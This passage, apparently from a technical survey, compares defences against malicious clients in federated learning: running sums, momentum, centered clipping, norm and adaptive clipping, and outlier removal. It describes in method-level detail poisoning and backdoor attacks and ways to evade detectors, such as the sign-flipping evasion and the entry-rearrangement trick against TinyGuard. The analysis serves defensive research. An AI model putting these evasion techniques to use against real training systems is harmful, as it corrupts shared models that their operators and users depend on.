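Restarting the sums prevents attackers from using the deviation allowed over all of training in one short period. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed this danger with an attack on an earlier algorithm that sums over all of training. Four of ten clients multiplied their gradients by −5 for five consecutive epochs (passes over the training data) and behaved honestly the rest of the time. Their total deviation was no larger than an honest client's could be, so the algorithm did not flag them, but the model collapsed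 within two epochs.

#### The guarantee and its noise assumption

If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, SafeguardSGD finds approximate local minima with high probability. More exactly, in at least a fixed share of rounds the gradient is no longer than a chosen ε, and the loss curves downwards by no more than √ε in any direction. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of rounds this takes is proportional to

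(α² + 1/n) d/ε⁴,

where α is the Byzantine share. For 12 attackers among 51 clients, the bracket is 0.075, nearly four times its value without attackers. The attack thus slows training, but ε can be as small as the server likes. Rules without memory have no such guarantee, since on some problems they keep a fixed error however long they run.

The theorem assumes that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this rules out even normally distributed noise. A footnote in the SafeguardSGD paper addresses this by allowing larger deviations if their probability falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. This does not cover the heavier tails that, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, are common in deep learning. The theorem also requires all honest clients to have the same expected gradient, which is a more serious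 restriction in federated learning.

#### Experiments in 2020

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier with ten clients, four of them Byzantine, using windows of one and six epochs. They used the client with the smallest distance S to its nearest majority of clients as the reference, and removed clients more than 1.5S away from it, or more than 7.5 away if S was below 5. The variance-matching attack used z = 0.3. In a second attack, designed against SafeguardSGD, the four clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 0.6, a factor just small enough to avoid removal. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a harder photograph collection with 100 classes, and Zeno is a rule that ranks gradients by how much they reduce the loss on a few samples held by the server.

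| Rule | CIFAR-10, variance-matching | CIFAR-10, reversed × 0.6 | CIFAR-100, variance-matching | CIFAR-100, reversed × 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients only | 91.7 | 91.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| SafeguardSGD | 91.8 | 89.3 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Zeno | 33.4 | 74.5 | 10.9 | 5.0 |
| Krum | 21.5 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Median of each parameter | 21.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 | 2.0 |

SafeguardSGD removed all four variance-matching attackers within the first 150 of about 70,000 rounds. After 100 rounds, the sums of honest clients were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, and the attackers' sums were at least 12.5 from those of honest clients. The ratio of about 2.2 matches the one in the table of running sums for z = 0.3 after 100 rounds. The arithmetic of drift therefore seems to describe a real network well, at least early in training.

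The comparison with other rules is less informative. Krum cannot handle four Byzantine clients out of ten. With three, Krum's CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 12.5 to 28.7 per cent under the reversed gradients, but was hardly better under variance-matching, at 22.4 per cent. The results table also omits plain averaging under the variance-matching attack, although Baruch and colleagues had found that averaging did best against it among the rules they tested.

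The second attack stayed below the thresholds, so SafeguardSGD caught none of the attackers, and accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 on CIFAR-100. When the attackers raised the factor from 0.6 to 0.7, SafeguardSGD sometimes caught them, and CIFAR-10 accuracy returned to normal.

SafeguardSGD is also vulnerable to crude noise because it still includes a flagged client's update in the current round's average. Every attacker can therefore get one update through before being excluded. Karimireddy and colleagues had four of ten clients send noise with a standard deviation of 10⁸, in either the first or the 2,000th round, and SafeguardSGD never recovered. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had assumed that the server would use a separate check to screen out updates far from the majority. Any of the robust norm tests could serve as this check. A server that keeps records of its clients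 therefore still needs to test each round's updates for large noise and scaling.

### Worker momentum

Clients can also do the averaging over time themselves. With worker momentum, as Karimireddy and colleagues propose it, each client i sends a running average m_i in place of its gradient g_i:

m_i ← (1 − β)g_i + βm_i.

The factor β, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081, and so on.

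Averaging leaves a constant shift unchanged, because the weights add up to 1, but it reduces independent noise. The variance of the noise is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is

(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = (1 − β)/(1 + β).

The standard deviation of an honest client's averaged update falls to about 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99.

In the model round with β = 0.9, the distance between two honest clients falls from 1.41 to 0.32. An attacker who still shifts by z = 1 is 1.03 away from honest clients, more than three times as far, and even a simple distance test would flag it. To be as close to honest clients as they are to each other, the attacker has to shrink its shift to 0.23σ_j. Twelve such attackers move the average by 0.05 per round instead of 0.24.

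Momentum therefore weakens a hidden attack by a factor of 4.4 at β = 0.9 and 14 at β = 0.99, but the remaining shift still adds up over the rounds. A very high β also makes the clients slow to react. With β = 0.99, gradients that clients computed on older models more than 100 rounds ago still make up 37 per cent of the average.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that worker momentum combined with a suitable robust rule makes the average squared gradient shrink in proportion to

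√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T),

where δ is the Byzantine share. The error approaches zero as T grows, and the noise only needs a bounded variance. The proof doesn't cover a fixed β of 0.9, however. It lets β approach 1 as training gets longer, so that the honest variance itself tends to zero and leaves attackers less and less room. It also guarantees only a point where the gradient is small, which may be a saddle point, whereas SafeguardSGD finds approximate minima.

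### Centered clipping

The robust rule that Karimireddy and colleagues designed for use with momentum is centered clipping. It removes no clients. The server limits how far each one can pull the result away from a centre v:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (m_i − v) × min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).

1. The server takes the result of the previous round as the centre v.
2. It computes the difference m_i − v for each client.
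3. It shortens every difference longer than τ to length τ, keeping its direction.
4. It adds the average of the differences to v. It can repeat the steps from the new centre, but one pass is the default.

No client can move the result by more than τ/n per pass. In the model round with β = 0.9, most honest updates lie about 0.23 from the previous result, so τ = 0.5 does not clip them. Twelve attackers can then shift the result by at most 12 × 0.5/51 ≈ 0.12, whether they send 10h or noise of any strength. Clipping around the previous result allows a tighter limit than clipping by norm alone, because with momentum the honest updates lie much closer to that result than to zero.

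The formal guarantee for centered clipping is weak. It holds only when at most 10 per cent of clients are Byzantine, and its constant of 4,000 would permit an error of 28 in a model round where honest steps have length 1. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve the constants.

Their experiments looked better. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and momentum β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Without momentum, the variance-matching attack significantly reduced accuracy under every rule, including centered clipping. Momentum generally helped all the rules, and centered clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The strength of the test is uncertain because the main text gives five attackers, while the appendix gives 11 and a z ≈ 1.06 that follows from 11.

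Momentum probably provided most of the protection against variance-matching, and clipping may have contributed little. In a test without momentum, accuracy was stable for values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000. The formula reduces to the plain average if no difference is longer than τ, and a shift within honest variation is unlikely to be as long as 1,000.

### Attacks on the clipping centre

Centered clipping has a predictable centre, v. The server sends out the model in every round, so an attacker who knows the learning rate can recover v from the difference between successive models. Özfatura and colleagues used this in their relocated orthogonal perturbation attack.

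1. The attacker computes v and estimates the mean honest update.
2. It picks a target direction between the two, usually close to v.
3. It takes a vector of ones, removes the part that points along the target, and scales the rest to length 1.
4. Every Byzantine client sends v plus this vector.

Other attacks add their shift to the current honest mean, so clipping shortens both the shift and the honest part. In this attack, the update differs from v only by the shift. With τ = 1 the server clips nothing, and the next centre already contains part of the shift. Momentum even helps the attacker, because it makes v change direction slowly, so the perpendicular shift keeps almost the same direction.

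With five attackers among 25 clients, this attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by nearly 35 per cent at β = 0.99, even though all clients had similar data. It reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy by 40 per cent. Centered clipping was also less stable than its inventors had claimed. With τ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and different data on each client, it failed to learn properly even without attackers.

The experiments covered centered clipping, the trimmed mean and a geometric median. None of these adds up a client's updates at the server, so the results don't show that the attack would survive a test of each client's record over many rounds. A persistent shift of length 1 should stand out in running sums, particularly when momentum has made honest clients so similar.

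One round might even be enough, because a test for unusually high similarity to the previous result, v, would flag the attackers. For τ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the malicious updates had an average cosine of 0.77 with v, compared with 0.2 for the mean honest update. Özfatura and colleagues take this as a sign of stealth, since a test for low similarity would flag honest clients more readily than attackers.

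Özfatura and colleagues' own defence makes the centre harder to predict. Their method, sequential centered clipping, sorts clients by their cosine similarity to v and forms small groups that randomly mix similar and dissimilar clients. The server clips the average of one group, moves the centre, and repeats this with the next group. With β = 0.9, accuracy under the attack was close to accuracy in training without an attack.

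### Checking a client against its own past

FLDetector (2022) compares each client with its own history, whereas SafeguardSGD compares clients' histories with each other. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) explain the reasoning behind FLDetector in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. An honest client computes all its updates from the same local data, so they satisfy certain consistency constraints from round to round. A malicious client that invents its updates usually violates these constraints.

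*Detecting Untargeted Attacks and Mitigating Unreliable Updates in Federated Learning* (Rahman, Elmahallawy et al., 2025) presents MineDetect, which uses clients' histories to find those that reverse their updates or add noise to them. It was developed for mines that train a shared model on sensor data. For each client, the server keeps a local average, which is the mean of the client's new update and its previous local average. The global average is the mean of all local averages. The server flags a client for reversal if its local average has a negative cosine with the global average, and for noise based on how much its local average has varied over recent rounds.

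In tests on mining data, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Rahman and colleagues report 5.94 per cent higher accuracy than the best competing method and an 8.2 per cent lower false positive rate. These attacks are much easier to detect than variance-matching. In the model round, a reversed update has a clearly negative cosine with the round's average, so the server can find the client without any history. An attacker that applies a constant shift at z = 1 has a positive cosine and varies less than an honest client, so it would pass a test for reversal or high variance.

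MineDetect also relies mostly on the last three rounds. Its local average gives the newest update a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4 and the next 1/8, which add up to seven-eighths of the total. Rahman and colleagues, who proposed MineDetect, criticise an earlier method for relying on the last three rounds, since attackers may behave normally in some of them. The averaging also reduces the noise in honest clients' updates only from σ to 0.58σ.

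Servers could also track each client's training loss, which should fall as the shared model improves, but a Byzantine client can report any value. Karimireddy and colleagues raise the same objection to reputation schemes that rely on clients to report correct statistics. A server with its own test data could measure the loss itself, but it would have to evaluate every client's model.

### PoisonedFL

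PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong propose, is designed to be consistent from round to round. The attacker draws a random plus or minus sign for each parameter and keeps these signs throughout training. In each round, its clients send these signs multiplied by magnitudes that the attacker estimates from earlier versions of the shared model. The attacker then checks statistically whether the model has moved in the chosen direction. If it hasn't, the attacker concludes that the server filtered out its updates, and sends smaller ones.

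PoisonedFL attacks a model without access to honest clients' updates or knowledge of the defence. In experiments on five datasets, it broke eight defences, including FLDetector, and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. FLDetector fails because it flags clients whose updates are inconsistent across rounds, while PoisonedFL's malicious clients send consistent ones.

That consistency should make the attack easier to detect in another way. Xie, Fang and Gong tried a detector that looks for clients whose signs stay the same over many rounds. They then evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

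Random flips would not hide the attack from running sums. If the attacker flips 10 per cent of the signs in each round, each parameter moves against the attack in about one round out of ten, and 80 per cent of the drift remains. At z = 1, the drift reaches 80σ after 100 rounds, compared with 10σ for honest noise. To reduce it to 10σ, the attacker would have to flip 45 per cent of the signs, and the attack would lose 90 per cent of its effect. A server could therefore use FLDetector's test to detect erratic clients and running sums to detect persistent ones.

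### Honest clients with unusual data

This combination still has trouble with honest clients whose data differ from everyone else's. Such a client is consistent with its own past and persistently different from the others, like PoisonedFL's clients. Suppose its data shift its expected update by a length of 0.3 in the model round. After 100 rounds, its running sum is about 33 away from those of the other honest clients, which are 14 apart. The sum of the attacker at z = 0.3 is 32 away from them.

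Longer observation doesn't separate an attacker from an honest client whose updates consistently differ from the others, because both drift in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the server raises its threshold to keep the honest client, an attacker can drift just as far. Judging clients over many rounds stops attackers from hiding in random noise, but they can still hide in lasting differences between clients, which momentum doesn't reduce either.

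This is the most serious objection for federated learning, where clients usually hold different data. The 2020 results for SafeguardSGD come from clients whose gradients had the same expected value, so they give little evidence of how many honest clients the test would expel when clients' data differ.

### Stable identities

A client's record is useful only if the client takes part again. In a cross-silo system, the same hospitals or companies take part in every round. In a cross-device system with a million phones and 51 clients per round, a given phone takes part about once in 20,000 rounds. The server never collects enough updates from that phone for a running sum, and the phone has no recent gradients to average, so momentum doesn't help either.

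Attackers can also come back under new names. Xie, Fang and Gong assume that the attacker injects fake clients, for example by running many simulated Android phones on a laptop. Karimireddy and colleagues reply that the operator can register all participants in advance, perhaps with some identification. Registration is practical for a group of hospitals but much harder for a public keyboard app.

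Judging clients over many rounds also requires the malicious clients to stay the same. Otherwise, each client's record contains only a few malicious updates, and the lower bound for rules without memory applies to every algorithm. To switch clients in every round, however, an attacker needs access to many more clients in total than it uses in any one round.

One variant of SafeguardSGD can tolerate slow changes in which clients are attackers. The server readmits all clients at the end of each long window, so the set of attackers only needs to stay the same within a window. Each reset lets clients with a temporary fault return, but it also readmits the attackers. In a test with six-epoch windows of about 3,000 rounds, the server caught the attackers within 150 rounds, and accuracy under the variance-matching attack remained good. Karimireddy and colleagues consider both versions problematic,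 because permanent removal is risky and resets depend on a well-chosen window.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't keep a running sum for each client. A protocol that reveals only distances would have to compute the distances between these sums, because they can't be worked out from the distances between updates within each round.

Worker momentum fits secure aggregation better because each client averages its own gradients before masking the result. The server can't check that a client has done this, but a robust rule is meant to limit or reject updates from Byzantine clients whether or not they comply. That rule still has to work on masked data.

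Karimireddy and colleagues state that centered clipping with a single pass is compatible with secure aggregation. Every client can work out the centre v from the models it receives, so it could clip its update's difference from v before masking it. A Byzantine client would skip the clipping, so the server would also need a cryptographic proof that each masked difference is no longer than τ. Even then, the server could limit the attackers' influence but would not learn which clients they were.

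## The case for limiting every update instead of removing outliers

A server can cap the length of every update and average them all. No client can then move the model far, so the server does not have to identify the hostile ones. An honest client with unusual data loses some influence but still contributes, whereas the server would discard its update if an outlier test wrongly flagged it.

### Norm clipping

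The simplest cap is norm clipping. The server picks a bound C and shortens every update longer than C to length C, without changing its direction:

clip(u) = u × min(1, C/‖u‖).

Each update has a weight of 1/n in the average, so if its length is limited to C, one client contributes at most C/n. Together, m clients pushing in the same direction contribute at most mC/n. In the model round, honest updates have a length of about 1.41. Setting C = 1.41 limits the contribution of one client to 0.028 and that of 12 clients to 0.33, compared with an honest step of length 1.

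The table gives the average for several attacks by 12 of the 51 clients, leaving out the honest clients' random deviations.

| The 12 clients send | Average without clipping | Average with C = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10h | 3.1μ | μ |
| −10h | −1.6μ | 0.53μ |
| Noise alone, τ = 0.05 | 0.76μ and a random shift of 0.34 | 0.76μ and a random shift of 0.10 |
| Variance-matching update, z = 1 | μ and a shift of 0.24 | μ and a shift of 0.24 |
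| Variance-matching update, z = 1.5 | μ and a shift of 0.35 | 0.95μ and a shift of 0.28 |

Clipping turns 10h back into h, so the attacker gains nothing by scaling. Stronger noise doesn't help either, because the random shift stays at 0.10 however large τ becomes. A lone attacker whose backdoor requires a change of length 0.33 needs about 12 rounds to make that change, and honest updates may undo it during that time. But clipping doesn't affect the variance-matching update at z = 1, because its length doesn't exceed that of an honest update.

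The 12 attackers can do the most damage to the honest step by sending vectors of length 1.41 pointing directly against μ. The average is then still 0.43μ, so the model moves forward, but more slowly. This protection weakens as training converges. If μ shrinks while the random deviations keep their length of 1, the attackers can reverse the step once μ is shorter than about 0.32, even if the server lowers C to match the honest updates.

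Karimireddy and colleagues use a similar argument to motivate centered clipping, which measures length from the previous round's result instead of from zero. If no honest update is longer than ρ, the server can clip every update to that length, and a hostile fraction δ of clients then contributes at most δρ to the average. With real clients, no such bound is guaranteed, so the server has to choose between a limit that clips some honest updates and one that lets attackers change the average more.

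### Fixed bounds and backdoors

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested fixed bounds on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each acting as a client with about 100 images. The server picked 30 clients per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model classify the 7s of 30 chosen writers as 1s. The attacker knew the bound and trained its update to stay within it after boosting. Discarding updates above the bound is no better than clipping them against such an attacker, because its updates never exceed the bound.

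In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. With 30 equally weighted clients, these bounds let the attacker contribute 0.10 and 0.17 per round, so a small difference in contribution separated failure from success. Adding a little random noise to the parameters made the bound of 5 work better. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, but a figure caption gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the noise about six times weaker.

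The set-up helped the defence because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked digits and so correct the model. Sun and colleagues also expected that better attacks might exist within the same bound.

*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports a much less favourable result. One attacker among 20 clients scaled its update to exactly the maximum permitted length. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked about 90 per cent of the time, while the model's normal accuracy was about 88 per cent. A single attacker was enough at every bound that still allowed the model to learn. Norm clipping therefore does not reliably stop a backdoor that an attacker builds up over many rounds, although it does prevent one client from replacing the model in a single round.

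Norm bounds also work with secure aggregation if clients can prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are within the bound. In 2019, Sun and colleagues called efficient proofs of this kind an open research problem. According to *Hammer and Anvil*, such proofs are now efficient.

### Adaptive bounds

A bound chosen before training may not suit every round. In *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) found that a bound of 2 worked well on MNIST when hostile clients reversed their gradients, but training collapsed when those clients trained on wrong labels instead. In another test with 15 clients, the same bound worked with three attackers, but accuracy fell below 50 per cent with four. They attribute this to honest clients' gradients growing longer when the model is damaged, so that a fixed bound shrinks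 the corrections that training needs.

The paper also proves that clipping updates to a fixed length C removes the guarantee of any robust rule applied afterward. Suppose all honest clients send the same update, of length 2C. Their deviation from the honest mean is zero, so a rule with a finite robustness coefficient must return exactly that update. After clipping, the rule receives only vectors of length C or less and cannot return it.

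Their own method, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), derives the bound from the updates in each round.

1. The server sorts the updates by length.
2. It computes k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋, where f is the number of Byzantine clients it prepares for.
3. It clips the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.
4. It passes all the updates to a robust rule such as the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum.

With 12 Byzantine clients among 51, k is 18, so ARC shortens the 18 longest updates to the length of the 19th. At most 12 of these 19 updates are hostile, so at least seven honest updates are as long as the bound or longer, and attackers can't raise it above the honest range. However, ARC also shortens at least six honest updates in every round unless their lengths are tied, and 18 if there are no attackers. In the model round this barely changes the honest updates, because their lengths hardly vary.

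#### What clipping adds to a robust rule

A robust aggregation rule can return a vector longer than any honest update. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an attacker sends (1, 1). Taking the median of each parameter gives (1, 1), which is the attacker's update and is 1.41 times as long as each honest one. ARC first shortens the attacker's update to (0.71, 0.71), so the median has length 1, the same as the honest updates.

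Allouah and colleagues prove in general that the result after ARC is never longer than the longest honest update. Their proof assumes only that the rule's result is never longer than its longest input, which is also true of plain averaging. ARC also raises a rule's robustness coefficient by at most 2f/(n − 2f), or 0.89 in the model round, so the rule keeps a finite guarantee. Plain averaging has no finite coefficient, so they use ARC before a robust rule and not in place of one.

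Another theorem states that ARC can beat a lower bound on error that otherwise applies to every method when clients have different data. It requires honest clients' gradients to be small at the start of training. It also requires the Byzantine share to be within about 0.16 per cent of the highest share that methods can tolerate without the condition on gradients, so it probably explains little of what the researchers measured.

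#### Experiments with unequal data

Allouah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest clients and one attacker, and tested each rule against five attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the most damaging attack. Without attackers, accuracy was 76.5 per cent with unequal data and 70 per cent with very unequal data.

| Rule | Unequal data, no clipping | Unequal data, ARC | Very unequal data, no clipping | Very unequal data, ARC |
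|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Median of each parameter | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

ARC also had a large effect on MNIST when each honest client held images of roughly one digit. With one attacker among 11 clients, accuracy stayed near 15 per cent without ARC and was more than 85 per cent with it. ARC made little difference when clients had similar data and there were few attackers.

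The five attacks included variance-matching, with its strength chosen again at every step, but the table does not show how much ARC helped against it. All clients used momentum, which by itself weakens variance-matching, and only one client in 17 was hostile. Reversed gradients were the attack that completely ruined training without ARC in the most unequal case.

ABBR, the method in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), uses a harsher adaptive bound. In each round, the server shortens every update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update, which affects up to half the clients. A single Byzantine client could exploit this by sending an update of zeros. The server would then reduce every update longer than the median to zero, unless another check removed the attacker's update first.

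### Honest clients as outliers

The main argument against removing outliers is that an honest client may send an unusual update that is important. Karimireddy and colleagues construct examples in which the median and similar rules fail even when there are no attackers.

In one example, an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the average of 51 clients is typically within 0.14 of it. The median is always +1 or −1, however many clients take part. Krum has the same problem, because it returns one of the values it received. An outlier test based on the MAD also fails. If 26 clients send +1 and 25 send −1, the median is 1 and the MAD is 0. With a small enough positive minimum for the MAD, all 25 honest clients that sent −1 look like extreme outliers.

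Errors in this example are equally likely in both directions, so they partly cancel over many rounds, but skewed data cause a lasting error. Suppose honest values follow a power law with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, so that most are close to 1 and a few are much larger. The mean is 1.5, but the median is 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. This gap of 0.24 has the same sign in every round and does not shrink as clients are added. It equals 0.28 standard deviations, which is slightly more than the shift that 12 variance-matching attackers among 51 clients can cause in a plain average at z = 1.

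Clipping also distorts the result, but less than discarding values beyond the same threshold. The next table shows the effect of both methods on this distribution with a very large number of honest clients.

| Rule | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | 0 |
| Median | 1.26 | −0.24 |
| Discard values above 2 | 1.29 | −0.21 |
| Reduce values above 2 to 2 | 1.38 | −0.13 |
| Discard values above 3 | 1.38 | −0.12 |
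| Reduce values above 3 to 3 | 1.44 | −0.06 |

This problem occurred in the imbalanced MNIST experiment, where Krum and the median learned only the two most common digits. Each of the 16 clients computed its gradient from a single image, and on average about 12 of them drew one of those two digits. Gradients from the same digit lie close together, so those from the rare digits were isolated. The trimmed mean and centered clipping let the rare-digit gradients influence the update and did not have this accuracy ceiling.

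An operator could easily miss the failure. The test data had the same imbalance as the training data, so a model that recognised two digits out of ten still scored 75 per cent. On test data with equal numbers of each digit, it would have scored 20 per cent.

Such failures depend on the data and the training method. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the median or Krum may be good enough for standard image tasks with large batches, where averaging over many images makes the noise nearly normal. They expect more trouble with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (*PRODIGY*, 2025) add that when clients hold very different data, no single honest gradient represents them all. Their method therefore averages many updates, weighted by similarity. It still gives the f lowest-scoring clients zero weight in every round, so it can exclude honest clients even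 when nobody attacks.

### The cost of false positives

Precision falls sharply when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are hostile, and a test catches 95 per cent of hostile clients and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. On average it flags

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 hostile clients
- 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 honest clients.

Only 16 per cent of the flagged clients are hostile. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent for that share to reach half.

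The harm from removing honest updates depends on which clients the test flags. If it flags a different random 5 per cent each round, the average loses little, because about 940 honest updates remain. But if it flags the same 50 clients every round because their data are unusual, the model never learns from them. These might be the only hospital departments that treat a rare disease, or the only phone users who write in a minority language.

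When a server permanently removes the clients it flags, random false alarms add up. If each honest client has an independent 5 per cent chance of being flagged in every round, about half of them will be gone after 14 rounds. Such a server therefore needs a far lower false positive rate than one that only drops the flagged update for the current round.

In this example, clipping offers nearly the same protection without these losses. If honest updates have a length of 1.41 and the server clips to that length, the 10 hostile clients contribute at most 10 × 1.41/1,000 ≈ 0.014 to the average, so removing them would prevent little further damage in any one round. The case for removal is stronger when 12 of 51 clients are hostile. They can still contribute 0.33 after clipping, and a larger share of the flagged clients will be hostile.

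### Bias and persistent attackers

Supporters of removal can reply that clipping also reduces the influence of honest clients with rare data, though less than removal does. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), one benefit of clipping is that it stops large updates from skewed data from having a disproportionate effect. But an update may be large because the model performs badly on that client's data. The survey also notes that too strict a threshold can hinder learning.

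More training doesn't remove the resulting error. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. The best value is 0 for nine of them and 10 for the tenth, and each client sends the difference between its best value and the current one. Plain averaging settles at 1. With updates clipped to C = 2, training settles at about 0.22, where nine updates of −0.22 balance the tenth client's clipped update of 2. Discarding updates longer than 2 would leave the parameter at 0. Clipping therefore preserves some of the tenth client's influence, but less than a quarter of what it has under plain averaging.

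A looser bound reduces this bias but lets attackers change the model more. Adaptive bounds do not remove this tradeoff, because they are based on the lengths of most clients' updates and so still shorten the tenth client's much longer ones.

A server that only clips also never removes an attacker. The 12 variance-matching clients at z = 1 can keep pushing the average until training ends. A server that identified them after 10 of 100 rounds could avoid the other 90 rounds of damage. It could also tell a hospital that its equipment is faulty. A server can combine clipping with detection by limiting every update immediately and keeping each client's record for a later decision.

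### Shrinking flagged updates

FeRA, the method in *Defending the Edge*, keeps flagged clients in the average but gives their updates a tenth of their usual weight, so that an honest client wrongly flagged for its unusual data can still contribute something.

FeRA applies its MAD test to changes in the model's internal outputs rather than to the length of the update. The server runs each client's model on 64 images of its own and records the outputs of the layer just before the final classification. It subtracts the shared model's outputs and measures how strongly the differences vary along their main direction. It then divides each client's value by the median across clients to get the spectral ratio, and applies its cut-off of 6 MADs to that ratio.

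A second filter is designed to catch backdoors that do not inflate updates. It ranks the clients in each round on three measures and flags any client that is in the lower half for variation in its outputs, the lower half for alignment between its model and the shared model, and the top 40 per cent for similarity to its closest match among the other clients. If the three measures were independent, the filter would flag about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 per cent of clients even without an attack. With so many potential false alarms, shrinking updates is safer than dropping them.

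The experiments used 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and drew 10 clients per round. On CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, six backdoor attacks succeeded on average 93 per cent of the time without a defence, 87 per cent with Multi-Krum and 2 per cent with FeRA. FeRA's false alarms did little harm in this setting, since without an attack it lowered accuracy only from 88.7 to 88.4 per cent. With very unequal data, eight attacks succeeded against FeRA 7.6 per cent of the time on average.

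The MAD test was essential against Anticipate, an attack that plans its updates around what other clients will do later. The backdoor succeeded 96 per cent of the time with the second filter alone and 2 per cent of the time with the MAD test added. An attack designed to evade both filters, by limiting the length of its updates and imitating the direction of honest ones, succeeded 11 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

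*Defending the Edge* calls the reduction clipping, but multiplying by 0.1 sets no upper limit on an update's size. In the model round, it would turn 10h into h, which is harmless. If the 12 attackers sent 1,000h instead, each would contribute 100h after the reduction, and the average would be about 24 times the honest step. Shortening flagged updates to the median length before multiplying by 0.1 would limit their size and still keep wrongly flagged clients in the average.

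## How much damage fits within honest variation

Outlier tests and clipping both let through updates that resemble honest ones, so the protection they offer depends on how much harm such updates can do.

In the model round, 12 variance-matching attackers at z = 1 shift the plain average by 0.24, while the random deviations of the 39 honest clients shift it by √39/51 ≈ 0.12. The attack is only about twice as large as the noise that training tolerates in every round, but it does far more harm because the attackers choose its direction and keep it the same from round to round.

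### Direction and persistence

Honest noise spreads over 10,000 dimensions, so it typically amounts to 0.12/√10,000 ≈ 0.0012 along any single direction. The attackers put all of their 0.24 into one direction, about 190 times as much. The gap widens each round, as it does in clients' running sums.

| Rounds | Attackers' total shift | Honest noise, total length | Honest noise along the attackers' direction |
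|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 24 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 235 | 3.9 | 0.039 |

These totals assume that honest updates do not correct the drift, but in practice they do. Suppose the mean honest update removes a share c of the distance between the model and its best parameters in each round. The drift stops when this correction equals the shift of 0.24 per round, at a distance of 0.24/c. Honest noise alone keeps the model at a typical distance of 0.12/√(2c − c²). With c = 0.1, the distances are 2.4 for the attack and 0.28 for the noise. With c = 0.01, they are 24 and 0.87. A persistent shift is therefore most harmful in directions that training corrects slowly.

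### TinyGuard's adaptive attacker

Mahdavi and colleagues make the strongest claim that hidden attackers are harmless. They simulated an attacker who knows everything about TinyGuard and searches for an update g that has a normal fingerprint but pushes the model in a chosen direction v. The search minimises

λ_s ‖φ(g) − φ(h)‖² − λ_a cos(g, v),

where φ(h) is the fingerprint of an honest update h, and g must be as long as h. A larger stealth weight λ_s makes the attacker care more about the fingerprint and less about the direction. The search method was projected gradient descent, which improves g in small steps and keeps it within the length constraint.

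With λ_s = 0.1, the update reached a cosine of 0.33 with v, and its fingerprint had a mean squared error of 0.000106. Raising λ_s to 1 reduced the error to 0.000009 and the cosine to 0.098. The cosine stayed at 0.071 for λ_s from 100 to 10,000. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that their features make it "mathematically impossible to be simultaneously stealthy and effective".

The experiment can't support that conclusion. It shows only that one search method, imitating one fingerprint, did not find a stealthy update with a high cosine. Such updates exist and are easy to construct. TinyGuard's features depend only on which values occur in each layer, not on which parameter has which value. An attacker can therefore rearrange an honest update's entries within each layer, placing the largest where v is largest and the smallest where v is smallest, without changing the fingerprint.

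For example, suppose a layer has four parameters, an honest update h is (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2), and the attacker wants to push the layer in the direction v = (−1, 2, 0, 1). The cosine between h and v is −0.33, but rearranging the entries of h as (−0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2) raises it to 0.98. In large layers, the rearranged update will have a cosine close to 1 if the entries of h and v have distributions of similar shape, and a lower one if they don't, such as when most entries of h are zero. A test that compares the directions of clients' updates might catch the rearranged update, but TinyGuard has no such test.

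The reported numbers are also hard to interpret as evidence of safety. An attacker only has to stay within the spread of honest fingerprints, not match one client's exactly. Mahdavi and colleagues also do not report which updates TinyGuard flagged. In the model round, the L1 norm alone varies so much that two honest clients' fingerprints would differ by hundreds of times the error of 0.000106 that they call detectable. This comparison would change if they rescaled the features before the experiment.

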